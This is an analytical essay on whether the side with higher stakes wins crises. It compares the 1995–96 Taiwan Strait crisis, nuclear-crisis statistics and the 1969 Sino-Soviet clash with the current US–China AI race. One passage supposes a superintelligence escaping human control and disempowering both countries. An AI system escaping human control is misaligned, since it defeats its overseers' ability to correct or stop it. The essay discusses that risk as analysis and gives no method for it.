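Whether both sides won also depends on the starting point. Both governments ended up better off than they were on the morning after the first March missiles, but compared with 1994 they had mostly regained what they had before, and now their relationship was more hostile and their armed forces were planning to fight each other. China did gain a public American statement on independence, and the United States gained a more cautious China. It is safer to say that neither side lost much than that both won. Either way, there is no clear loser whose defeat could show whether resolve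 or capability matters more.

### What China stood to lose

China's leaders had at stake territory they regarded as Chinese and the Communist Party's legitimacy. Ross's Chinese interviewees thought that failing to respond with force to a Taiwanese declaration of independence would damage the government's standing at home and its credibility in Asia.

Jiang had a personal stake too. In January 1995 he had offered Taiwan an eight-point proposal on reunification. Lee replied in April that "two sovereign entities" governed the two sides, and in May Clinton agreed to let him visit Cornell. Protesters at Tsinghua University in Beijing and elsewhere demanded a harsher response. According to Gunness and Saunders, Jiang at first preferred diplomacy, but hardliners in the party and the army pushed him towards force. A leader in that position may lose more by conceding than his country does.

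It is unclear how much Jiang's weakness mattered. Ross describes a leadership united in the belief that force was necessary, while Gunness and Saunders report that the decision to fire the first missiles was apparently not unanimous. They also cite a declassified intelligence report that is better evidence of high stakes. According to the report, Chinese leaders were fully aware that the missiles might help Lee but felt that "there was too much at stake not to take a strong stand."

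China's stakes may also have been lower than its leaders claimed. *Deterrence Theory and Chinese Behavior*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (2000), notes that a government can raise the value of what it is defending by how it describes it. By treating Taiwan as a matter of territorial integrity, Beijing made failure to gain an island it had never ruled look like a humiliating defeat. But when Mao wanted better relations with Washington in the early 1970s, he told the Americans that China could do without Taiwan for now and "let it come after 100 years".

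China's leaders also had much to lose from a war, because fighting the United States would have derailed the economic modernisation they relied on to manage China's social problems. Taiwan was important enough for them to take risks over it, but they had an economic reason to keep those risks small.

### What the United States stood to lose

American policy towards Taiwan suggests that the United States had modest stakes. Washington was willing to see Taiwan become part of China as long as this happened peacefully. RAND points out that this included accepting the military consequences, such as Chinese warships based in Taiwanese ports. The United States therefore had to persuade China that it would accept heavy losses over how unification happened, even though it seemed not to mind unification itself. RAND thought Chinese leaders might not believe this and might expect the Americans to stay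 out, or might take any American willingness to fight as a sign of secret support for independence.

But American officials were also thinking about the rest of Asia. Christopher later explained that countries in the region looked to the United States to preserve stability, so "we had to take action to calm the situation." The Defense Department did not want Chinese leaders to conclude that the United States had lost interest in the area. Officials also feared that if they did not respond to the missiles, China would go further next time, making the next crisis more dangerous.

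During the Cold War, sceptics in Europe similarly asked whether the United States would risk Chicago to save Paris. RAND suggests that the American promise to defend Western Europe was believable, to the extent that it was, because losing the region would eventually have endangered Chicago too. The remark about Los Angeles and Taipei likewise leaves out Japan, South Korea and every other government that was watching the crisis.

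It is hard to say whether those governments would have lost faith. Their public reactions were cautious because they feared both being abandoned and being dragged into a war over Taiwan, though Ross found signs of general support in private. He also accepts that leaders sometimes wrongly think backing down in one place will make them look weak everywhere. But American stakes depended on what American leaders believed, so a mistaken fear about allies could raise those stakes as much as a correct one.

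Which side cared more depends on the issue. China almost certainly cared more than the United States about whether Taiwan belonged to China, but the United States may well have cared more about whether China could fire missiles near Taiwan's ports without an American response.

### How Chinese leaders misjudged American stakes

Gunness and Saunders conclude that Chinese leaders felt they had higher stakes and greater resolve than the Americans, but did not understand how American interests in the region would affect Washington's response. The leaders seem to have thought of Taiwan as a matter between China and the United States, and on that view American stakes were small. The PLA appears to have concluded that American forces were unlikely to respond to its March exercises, and many Chinese leaders were surprised when the United States sent two carrier groups.

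Gunness and Saunders support this finding partly with the Los Angeles remark, which is poor evidence if the speaker was referring only to American nuclear threats. But Ross's interviews with Chinese policy analysts independently confirm the surprise.

A government can therefore be right about how much it cares and still misjudge a crisis if it looks only at its opponent's interest in the disputed territory. This mistake is easiest to make when the opponent cares most about what third countries will think.

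### Inferring resolve from the result

Much of the argument over 1996 is circular. People who think China won say that its greater resolve explains the three no's, and then cite the three no's as proof of its greater resolve. One could use the same reasoning to conclude that the United States was more resolute, because it sent the carriers and China left out two missile tests.

A fair test needs evidence from before the outcome was known. In the spring of 1995, an analyst could have looked at several things.

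| Evidence available before the crisis | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Past commitments | Some 45 years of threats to use force against independence | "Grave concern" about the use of force, but no promise to fight |
| Willingness to wait or compromise | Mao had set the issue aside in the early 1970s | Would accept peaceful unification |
| Pressure on the leader at home | Hardliners and nationalists wanted a firm policy | Congress strongly supported Taiwan |
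| Other interests at risk | Economic growth | Alliances in Asia, trade and arms control with China |

On this evidence, China had more at stake in Taiwan's status, but by a smaller margin than its leaders claimed. Records of private discussions are better evidence of resolve than the table is. Several participants in a late February 1996 briefing by Clinton's military advisers recall him considering the risk of nuclear escalation and saying, "We've got to do all we can to avoid this." Less than two weeks later he approved sending the carriers, so he was evidently willing to run a small risk, though not a large one.

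Estimates made in advance can also turn out to be wrong, so they are worth testing. If higher stakes were enough to win, China should have held out in the autumn of 1995. Instead, it dropped its demands over Taiwan and accepted a lesser summit than it wanted. Ross thinks China was only waiting for more leverage, and he may be right. But if a government needs leverage to benefit from having higher stakes, then stakes alone do not decide the outcome.

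### A theory that separates stakes from resolve

Ketian Zhang, a political scientist at George Mason University, avoids part of the problem by asking when China chooses to coerce other countries, whether or not it succeeds. The *Introduction* (2023) to her book on Chinese coercion sets out what she calls a cost-balancing theory, in which China coerces one country partly to gain a reputation for resolve with others. China weighs this benefit against the economic cost, which depends on how much it relies on the target for markets, supplies and capital. It also weighs the benefit against what Zhang calls the geopolitical backlash cost, the chance that other states will strengthen their alliances against China or that a great power will be drawn into a military confrontation.

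The importance of the issue is a separate variable. The theory predicts that China will use coercion when it badly needs to look resolute and the economic cost is low. When the need and the cost are both high, China should coerce only over the most important issues, such as Taiwan and Tibet. If it faces a severe backlash, it should prefer sanctions, or harassment by coast guard ships, to military force.

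Because Zhang separates these variables, she can explain why China treats similar offences differently. In 2007 the leaders of Germany and Australia both met the Dalai Lama, the Tibetan spiritual leader, but China imposed harsh sanctions on Germany and did nothing to Australia. Zhang counts 67 cases of Chinese coercion between 1990 and 2020, and only nine involved military means, so China's leaders care about many things that they will not risk a fight over.

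Zhang (2023), in *Coercion in Cross-Strait Relations*, finds that the missiles of 1995–96 were the largest case of military coercion in the disputes she studied, and attributes their scale to Taiwan's status as a "core interest". That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Taiwan was presumably just as important in 1992, when the United States sold it the F-16s and China fired no missiles. Zhang acknowledges that her theory does not fit the 1992 case perfectly and that economic concerns were prominent in it. An issue's importance may make China willing to use force without determining when it does so. The explanation also becomes circular if analysts judge an issue's importance by how hard China fought over it.

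The theory also complicates Ross's account. If China uses coercion to impress third countries, it was probably protecting its own reputation in 1996, as the United States was. Both may still have succeeded. China completed most of its exercises and the United States sent its ships, so each could claim not to have backed down.

### More recent judgements of resolve

The Chinese belief that higher stakes bring an advantage has outlasted the crisis. Saunders heard it from PLA officers and Chinese officials between 2011 and 2018. He and Gunness describe several changes that might strengthen the Chinese case. Xi Jinping is far more secure than Jiang was, and the party has tied unification to its goal of national "rejuvenation" by 2049, which would make failure more damaging. In the United States, partisan divisions and weariness after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would make it harder for a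 president to win support for a confrontation.

Gunness and Saunders think Chinese leaders now understand American interests in Asia better than they did in 1996, and so have less reason to expect the United States to stay out. They also note that the risk of escalation with a nuclear power would make it hard for the United States to decide to intervene, but they do not say which government would give in first.

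Zhang puts more weight on the harm coercion can do to China. She thinks China is highly likely to use military coercion over Taiwan again because the island remains a core interest. But she describes a cautious government that usually prefers other methods, and she names only two exceptions since 2000, the border dispute with India and the response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. She argues that how far China will go depends on its trade and on how its neighbours might react, as well as on how much it wants Taiwan. Other governments can influence both China's trade and its neighbours' reactions. RAND similarly argued in 2000 that the best deterrent might be China's fear of driving its neighbours to band together against it.

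## What other nuclear crises show about resolve and superiority

The 1995–96 crisis is a single case, and people who disagree about who won it also disagree about what it proves. Political scientists have tried to learn more by comparing many crises, including in two studies published in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization*. Kroenig found that a state with a larger nuclear arsenal than its opponent is more likely to win a crisis. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons do not help a state get its way by making threats.

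### Kroenig's 52 pairs

Kroenig studied 52 dyads, or pairs of nuclear states opposed in a crisis. Higgins et al. re-analysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and count 26 disputes between 1946 and 2001. The two figures agree if each dispute appears twice, once from each side's point of view. Scoring the sides separately allows for a crisis that both won, as Ross thinks happened in 1996, or that neither won.

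In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, Kroenig counts a state as superior if its arsenal is larger than its opponent's, and as the winner if it achieves its basic goals. He took the outcomes from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which other scholars had long used. After allowing for each side's conventional forces, its second-strike capability and the stakes of the crisis, he found that superior states were over ten times more likely to win than inferior ones. He found only "some support" for the idea that stakes affect the outcome.

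Kroenig's result counts against the idea that a weaker state can win by caring more, but stakes are much harder to measure than warheads. Researchers need a proxy they can use for every crisis, such as each country's distance from the disputed territory. By that measure, China had more at stake in Taiwan than the United States did, but the measure leaves out American fears about allies in the rest of Asia. A rough proxy usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is, so the result does not show that stakes matter little.

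The finding about superiority is also less secure than the "ten times" figure makes it seem. Higgins et al. call it "extremely unrobust" and say it does not hold under other reasonable ways of modelling the data. With only 26 disputes, a few debatable judgements can change the result. Some of the disputes are also not independent, since a single crisis that set the United States and Britain against the Soviet Union would count as two. For much of the Cold War, the superior state was usually the United States, which was also richer than its opponents and had more allies. Kroenig controls for conventional forces, but it is difficult to separate the effect of a large arsenal from the effects of everything else that made the United States powerful.

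Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, doubts both the explanation and the numbers. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, he argues that Kroenig does not answer the older case against superiority made by Jervis and others.

The 1995–96 crisis falls within Kroenig's period, but whether it supports him depends on how the outcome is coded. The United States had about thirty times as many warheads as China. The case supports Kroenig if the United States won by protecting its reputation, and counts against him if China won by getting the three no's. If both won, the case is not evidence either way about superiority. The coding also depends on the end date, because China had won almost nothing from Washington by March 1996 but had a public statement from Clinton by the summer of 1998.

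### Threats that demand a change

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at compellence, the use of threats to force others to change their behaviour. Using Sechser's dataset of more than 200 military threats of this kind that governments made between 1918 and 2001, they found that nuclear states were no more successful than states without nuclear weapons.

Preble and Ruiz (2026), who oppose the pursuit of superiority in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, cite figures from a 2017 book. Threats succeeded 16 percent of the time when only the challenger had nuclear weapons, and 33 percent of the time when the challenger had none. These figures don't show that acquiring a bomb halves a country's chances, because nuclear states may have made larger demands or faced more stubborn opponents. The data also begin in 1918, so they include threats made before any country had nuclear weapons.

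Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats rarely compel because nuclear weapons cannot seize territory and threats to use them are hard to believe. Preble and Ruiz connect credibility to stakes. A country under attack at home is defending something vital, so its threat to retaliate is believable, whereas a country making demands usually wants something it could live without. If they are right, the target of a compellent threat often has more at stake than the challenger, and many of the failures in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may be cases of a weaker state holding out for that reason.

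The challenger's own strength may add to the problem. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser reviews several explanations for the poor record of American threats. His own is that targets resist to protect their reputations, because a powerful state cannot credibly promise not to make more demands. Other scholars think powerful states ask for too much. On either account, a challenger's strength raises its target's resolve, because it makes conceding worse and the target will accept more risk to avoid it. This differs from Kroenig's theory, in which superiority raises the resolve of the state that has it.

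### Kroenig's objections

Later that year the blog Duck of Minerva, which had reported on the two articles side by side, published arguments from both sides. Kroenig (2013) argued that readers should not trust Sechser's dataset, because a new measure should broadly agree with accepted ones and this one produced "bizarre" results. In the published analysis, almost no variable was related to success, not even nuclear weapons, the conventional balance or the stakes. In the online appendix, a challenger's nuclear weapons were associated with failure in 10 of 29 models, and greater conventional strength was associated with failure in seven. Kroenig thought no plausible theory could explain why weakness would help a state coerce others, and he concluded that the coding must favour weak states.

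He also called the argument about territory a straw man, since no serious scholar in fifty years had claimed that nuclear weapons could seize land or that threatening to use them was easy. Brinkmanship was supposed to solve the problem of how to make such threats.

A reader who checked the same appendix replied that the conventional balance was statistically significant in only one of 69 models. If so, the data do not show that weakness helps, so Sechser and Fuhrmann had no strange finding to explain. Kroenig answered that his main concern was nuclear weapons, the subject of the study. He is right that 10 of 29 models is a lot to ignore, but a surprising result does not by itself prove that a dataset is wrong.

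He had also joked that the data reversed Thucydides' line about the strong doing what they will and the weak suffering what they must. Another reader pointed out that the line comes from a threat that failed. Athens was far stronger than the island of Melos, but the Melians refused to submit, so the Athenians took the island by force, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

In their published analysis, Sechser and Fuhrmann found one factor that was consistently related to success, which they called "resolve". They measured it by whether the challenger made a show of force. That is a poor measure of how much risk a government will accept, because a show of force also depends on having the forces to make one. Both China and the United States made shows of force in March 1996.

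### What counts as success

The two studies can both be right, because they ask different questions.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Nuclear states facing each other in a crisis | Military threats demanding a change, by any state |
| Comparison | Larger arsenals against smaller ones | Challengers with nuclear weapons against those without |
| Success | The state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in to the threat |

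A state that wants nothing to change can achieve its goals in a crisis without compelling anyone. The United States arguably did so in 1996, when it sent the carriers to protect its reputation. RAND doubts that the carriers even deterred China, because China probably would not have invaded or escalated its harassment anyway. In a list of compellent threats, China would be the challenger, and its threat would be judged by whether Washington and Taipei met its demands.

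Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose book Sechser was reviewing, argued that American threats became less effective once the United States could fight with little sacrifice, because a threat that takes little sacrifice to carry out does not prove that a government is determined. She found that 55 percent of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. But she had only 11 cases from the Cold War and eight from later, and Sechser disputes three of the cases she counted as successes.

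In May 1953, US Secretary of State Dulles supposedly sent China a secret nuclear ultimatum that ended the Korean War. Sechser says there is no evidence that it reached Chinese officials, or that China conceded anything it had not already agreed to. In 1970, the US Navy went to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. The ships were there to deter the Soviet Union, and mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. In 1972, the United States bombed North Vietnam, which then signed a peace agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. The bombing would not count as a successful threat in any case, because a threat has failed if the government that made it has to carry it out.

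If those three cases are not counted as successes, the Cold War success rate falls from six in eleven to three in eleven, or 27 percent, and the difference that Chamberlain wanted to explain almost disappears. Sechser calls the three cases ambiguous rather than clear failures, and a few ambiguous cases can change the result in any dataset this small, including his own.

Preble and Ruiz think comparing crises statistically is misguided, because it treats them as interchangeable when each one depended on particular leaders and on luck. They also accuse believers in superiority of leaving out concessions by the stronger side. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Coding the crisis as an American victory leaves out Kennedy's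 concessions. But studying one crisis closely can't show whether its outcome was typical, so the statistics are still useful.

### Disputes that never became crises

Any list of crises leaves out the disputes that governments settled before a crisis began. In Powell's model, these include many of the disputes where one side obviously cared more.

Suppose the weaker state clearly has more at stake in each of 100 disputes. In 80 of them, the stronger state sees this and concedes before a crisis develops. In the other 20 it holds out, usually because it also cares a great deal, and it wins 15. The weaker state therefore gets its way in 85 of the 100 disputes. But a researcher who looks only at the crises will find that it won five of 20, and may conclude that caring more helps little.

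Washington's pressure on Lee in 1999 may be a real example. China got some of what it wanted without a military confrontation with the United States, so a list of nuclear crises would probably not record it as a Chinese success.

Selection can hide the effect of strength in the same way. If most weak countries give a powerful neighbour what it wants before it has to ask, the neighbour will need to threaten only the stubborn ones, and many of its threats will fail. One of Kroenig's readers suggested the opposite pattern for weak challengers. Losing to a stronger state would hurt them badly, so they avoid crises unless the odds are good. Their success rate would then be high because they chose their crises carefully, and we could infer little from it about how they would do if they started more.

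Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann had themselves ruled out this explanation in their appendix. The blog's editor was not persuaded, and doubted that anyone could deal with the problem properly without experiments. Kroenig reports that his own finding also survives a correction for selection into crises. Such a correction typically estimates which pairs of states are likely to end up in a crisis, using facts such as the distance between them, and adjusts the results accordingly. This helps with differences the researcher can observe, but much less with resolve, because the data don't show whether a government conceded early after judging that its opponent would not back down.

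### The Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969

China gave way to the Soviet Union in the border crisis of 1969, which looks like the opposite of what believers in resolve expect. The dispute was about territory China claimed, and China had been willing to start the fighting. But it was much weaker than the Soviet Union and had tested its first nuclear weapon only five years earlier.

RAND's account begins with the Soviet build-up along the border in the second half of the 1960s. In August 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, a communist country that had stepped out of line, and Chinese leaders probably felt they had to show that nobody could bully them. On 2 March 1969 there was a major clash on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. (RAND also mentions another theory, that China wanted to provoke the Soviet Union into using force so that other communist parties would see what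 it was like.)

On 15 March the Soviets started a larger fight on the same island. Moscow wanted talks but did not get them. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders on 21 March, they replied the next day that a call was "unsuitable" and that he should use diplomatic channels.

The Soviets then widened the dispute. Later that year, clashes broke out on the border of Xinjiang, a region in the far west of China where Uighur separatists had set up a republic under Soviet influence in the 1940s. The clashes took place a few miles from a Soviet railhead and several hundred miles from any Chinese one, which led Henry Kissinger, then the American national security adviser, to conclude that the Soviets had started them. Soviet publications discussed separatist feeling in Xinjiang and reminded China of three earlier Soviet campaigns in the Far East.

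The nuclear hints came in August. On the 18th, a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked a State Department specialist over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. That month, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* described China's nuclear potential as a danger to the whole world, and a general from the Soviet nuclear missile forces took command of the Far Eastern Military District. China eventually agreed to negotiate.

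This fits Kroenig's finding but not Preble and Ruiz's general claim that leaders in nuclear crises did not feel that superiority gave them leverage. The Soviet government tried to use its superiority as leverage. It is harder to say whether the nuclear hints made the difference, because the Soviets were also threatening China's hold on Xinjiang and had a large army on the border.

But China conceded little. It stopped its attacks and agreed to the talks that Moscow had been requesting since March, without giving up its territorial claims. The talks did not settle the border, and a 1991 agreement gave Zhenbao to China. As in 1996, one side got a limited concession that the other could make without serious loss.

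Soviet pressure also changed what China stood to lose. In March China risked a fight over a small island, but by August its leaders had to consider losing their nuclear weapons and perhaps a large part of their country. They may have cared more about the island than the Soviets did, but not enough to risk that. A stronger state can therefore overcome an opponent's resolve over a small issue by threatening something much larger, if the opponent has an easy way to back down.

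### When there is no way out

A threat works only if the target believes it will be safe if it complies, and in the autumn of 1950 China seems not to have believed this. The United States had atomic bombs and China had none, but China still entered the Korean War against American troops. Mao believed that American actions in Korea and the Taiwan Strait were the prelude to an attack on China, so he expected American bombing whether he stayed out or not. RAND thinks a stronger American threat might not have kept China out of the war.

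The formula for critical risk, (W − C)/(W − D), gives the same result. If a government thinks conceding will lead to the same disaster as fighting, C equals D, the fraction equals one, and the government should hold out however great the danger. The American case is not a clean test of nuclear superiority, because Washington was relying mostly on assurances, such as a promise not to attack Chinese territory. But the assurances failed because Mao did not believe he would be left alone, and threats would probably have failed for the same reason.

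RAND also records that the Soviet Union failed to deter China from attacking Vietnam in 1979, ten years after it had forced China to negotiate. The Soviet Union still had nuclear superiority over China at the time of the attack.

*On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests why the record is so uneven. It assumes that the nuclear balance matters militarily, which favors Kroenig's side. Even then, greater nuclear capability clearly improves a country's security only in narrow circumstances. It may get the country better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

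Kroenig's result therefore gives reason to doubt that higher stakes will reliably offset an opponent's superiority, but it is too fragile to show that superiority usually wins. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result is more encouraging for a weaker state, but mainly when that state is refusing a demand. A weaker state making the demand, as China was in 1996, has less reason for hope, since even challengers without nuclear weapons failed in about two-thirds of their attempts.

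## Whether the state behind in AI has more to lose

A weaker state can benefit from its stakes only if they are higher than its rival's. China is behind the United States in AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has more to lose. The difference in stakes depends partly on the size of the American lead, since a rival a few weeks ahead could do China far less harm than one several years ahead.

### The size of the gap

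Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer. The figure is an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States. Although many of the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, Alibaba offers some strong models only through its own service, and OpenAI and Google have both released open ones.

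*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading models at cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI warns that we can't infer anything about other abilities from these results.

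Two direct comparisons of the countries give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and put it about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of only two months. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times as high. The two were nearly level in mathematics, but on a private software test GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek's model 44 percent.

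Critics have questioned CAISI's result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI may have political motives, and that its data show the gap widening while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. Interconnects AI objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train the models to use.

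The newest figures are no better for China. On 16 October, the best open model was six to seven months behind at cyberattacks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the overall gap could reach nine months. He blamed American controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest ever. A 3 percent gap and a seven-month gap could describe the same pair of models, because scores on many tests bunch together near the top.

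Rankings also change fast. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Even in July, it was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while they completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

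A gap of seven or eight months is a reasonable estimate for models the public can use. It leaves out models that companies have built but not released, and the chips and data centres needed to run models at scale. China has less computing power, so it might be unable to compete even with identical models. A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much harm the leader could do. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, eight months could bring far more progress than they do now.

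### What China's government might lose

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the debate over whether China would sabotage an American attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He first examines the claim that China will expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States succeeds and no other country has anything similar.

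In this argument, a small lead grows once one country's AI can do AI research by itself, because each improvement helps to produce the next. The leader then uses its advantage to hold back its rivals' AI, expand its own industry and build new weapons, until no rival can resist it. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. If the United States led, China's government could not count on being left in place, since Washington has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its interests. An American promise not to do so would be hard to trust, because nobody could enforce it once the United States had that advantage.

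Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt this. China can keep its missile control systems off outside networks, and Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would probably fail to disable every warhead. Dozens might survive to be launched in retaliation. The United States might also decide that crushing China wasn't worth it, even if it could. And if China could copy or steal American models quickly enough, the United States would never gain a large lead.

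Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that there will be any sudden leap. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to check its discoveries and factories would still have to make its products, which could take years. On this view, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the other. He may be right about the pace, but a slow change can still leave a country badly behind, and China would then have to decide at which small step to object.

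Delaney counts China as disempowered if either the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. These are different losses. Poland's communists lost power in 1989 and Poland survived, whereas the Soviet Communist Party and the Soviet Union both ended in 1991. A ruling party might also stay in power after its country has lost much of its influence abroad. China's leaders would decide how much risk to run, and for them personally the fall of the party might be as bad as a lost war. Ordinary Chinese people could live through a change of government much more easily than a nuclear war. The regime may therefore be willing to run risks that would make no sense for the country.

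A superintelligence that escapes human control is a separate danger. It could disempower both countries, whichever built it, so China would have as much reason to fear an American accident as an American victory. But Americans have the same reason to fear an accident, whether their own or China's. This danger gives both governments more to lose, but it doesn't show that either has more to lose than the other.

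### What Beijing appears to believe

China's stakes affect its resolve only if its leaders believe in them. Delaney puts the chance that the first claim is true at about 70 percent, but this is a forecast of Beijing's views, based mainly on his expectation that China will learn much more about advanced AI in the coming years. At present, according to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese views agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of "profound strategic disadvantage" approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and open models could win China influence abroad.

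Mazarr is summarising other people's research, and his own proposal for mutual restraint is easier to defend if Beijing isn't afraid. Delaney takes the danger more seriously but reports something similar. More of the influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models can be scaled up into superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be caught by surprise before its government has had a chance to threaten anyone.

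China's official policy is consistent with this picture. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. A government that expected a foreign superintelligence to end its rule would probably care more about reaching the frontier than about how many factories used AI. But such a government might do both and keep its frontier work secret.

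Chinese officials have also warned that AI threatens security and governance, according to The Korea Times. They may fear for the regime, but AI could weaken the party's control at home even if the United States stopped all its AI research. Warnings about governance are therefore poor evidence that Beijing fears an American lead.

China's public boasts are not good evidence either. A state newspaper that reports a gap of 3 percent makes the country sound safe, and a government trying to convince Washington that it was desperate would probably do the opposite. But Beijing may want to reassure investors and its own people, whatever its leaders say in private. Better evidence would be a Chinese demand for limits on American AI projects, or internal documents that treated an American breakthrough as a threat to the party's rule. In 1995, by contrast, Beijing told Washington exactly which promises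 it wanted on Taiwan.

### What Washington appears to believe

American leaders also describe AI as a race their country must win. The White House titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the Race". But leaders can use a slogan without risking anything, so it is weak evidence of how much they would risk.

Washington's actions are more convincing than its officials' statements. It has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, although American companies lose business as a result. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models. These actions suggest that the government values its lead, but they do not show that it would risk a war to keep it.

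Investment is harder to interpret. The Stanford AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Investors hope to profit, and they might spend just as much if China had no AI industry.

Mazarr writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. They can therefore call the race vital without expecting to lose it. If China took the lead, the argument about disempowerment would apply to the United States, and American leaders might become much more afraid. Even then, a president who lost the race could be voted out and his party could later return to power, while China's Communist Party, once removed, might never return. This difference is the best reason to think China's leaders have more at stake, though it matters only if they expect an American lead to result in their removal.

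### The dialogue announced in September 2026

The two governments have begun to discuss the dangers AI poses to both. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks. Days later, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

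The White House called its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the name is not an admission that superintelligence is coming. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new name, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". We can infer little from the wording about what either government expects the technology to do.

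The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two countries expected to start sharing methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said each would also be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident.

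The announced terms all concern accidents, misunderstandings and loss of control. None limits how fast either country may develop AI or how large its lead may grow. If Beijing thought an American lead would destroy it, an incident channel would be surprisingly little for it to accept. But it may have asked for more in private and been refused, or it may expect to catch up. The dialogue is better evidence that both governments take accidents seriously than that either fears the other will win.

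### When both governments think they must win

In the earlier example, the weaker state had a critical risk of 0.20 and the stronger state 0.10, so the weaker one could hold out longer. The stronger state's figure was low because it gained only 10 by winning. Suppose the dispute is now over AI. The leader wins if it keeps racing ahead and concedes if it slows down, the follower wins if it makes the leader slow down, and disaster is a war between them. If the leader comes to value winning at 40, as the follower does, and its other numbers stay the same, its critical risk is

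40/(40 + 90) = 0.31.

The follower's figure is still 0.20, so its advantage is gone. The follower can regain the advantage if it thinks that conceding would bring down its government, which makes conceding 60 points worse. But the leader may also think that conceding would bring down its own government.

| What the governments believe | Leader's critical risk | Follower's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
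| Only the follower has much to gain | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Both value winning at 40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| The follower also thinks conceding threatens its survival | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Both think conceding threatens their survival | 0.77 | 0.50 |

In the last case the leader is again more resolute, because it would lose 90 in a war while the follower would lose 160. The numbers are invented, but they show that fear for its survival would make China the more resolute side only if the United States did not have a similar fear.

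Whether Americans have that fear depends largely on what China asks of them. If both countries slowed down and each could check the other's compliance, the United States would remain a great power and give up only the chance to dominate. Delaney thinks this could satisfy most American aims. If neither could check, American leaders might expect China to keep working in secret and overtake them, so slowing down would look like a threat to their own survival. A modest demand that both sides can verify therefore helps the follower, because it lowers the leader's stakes.

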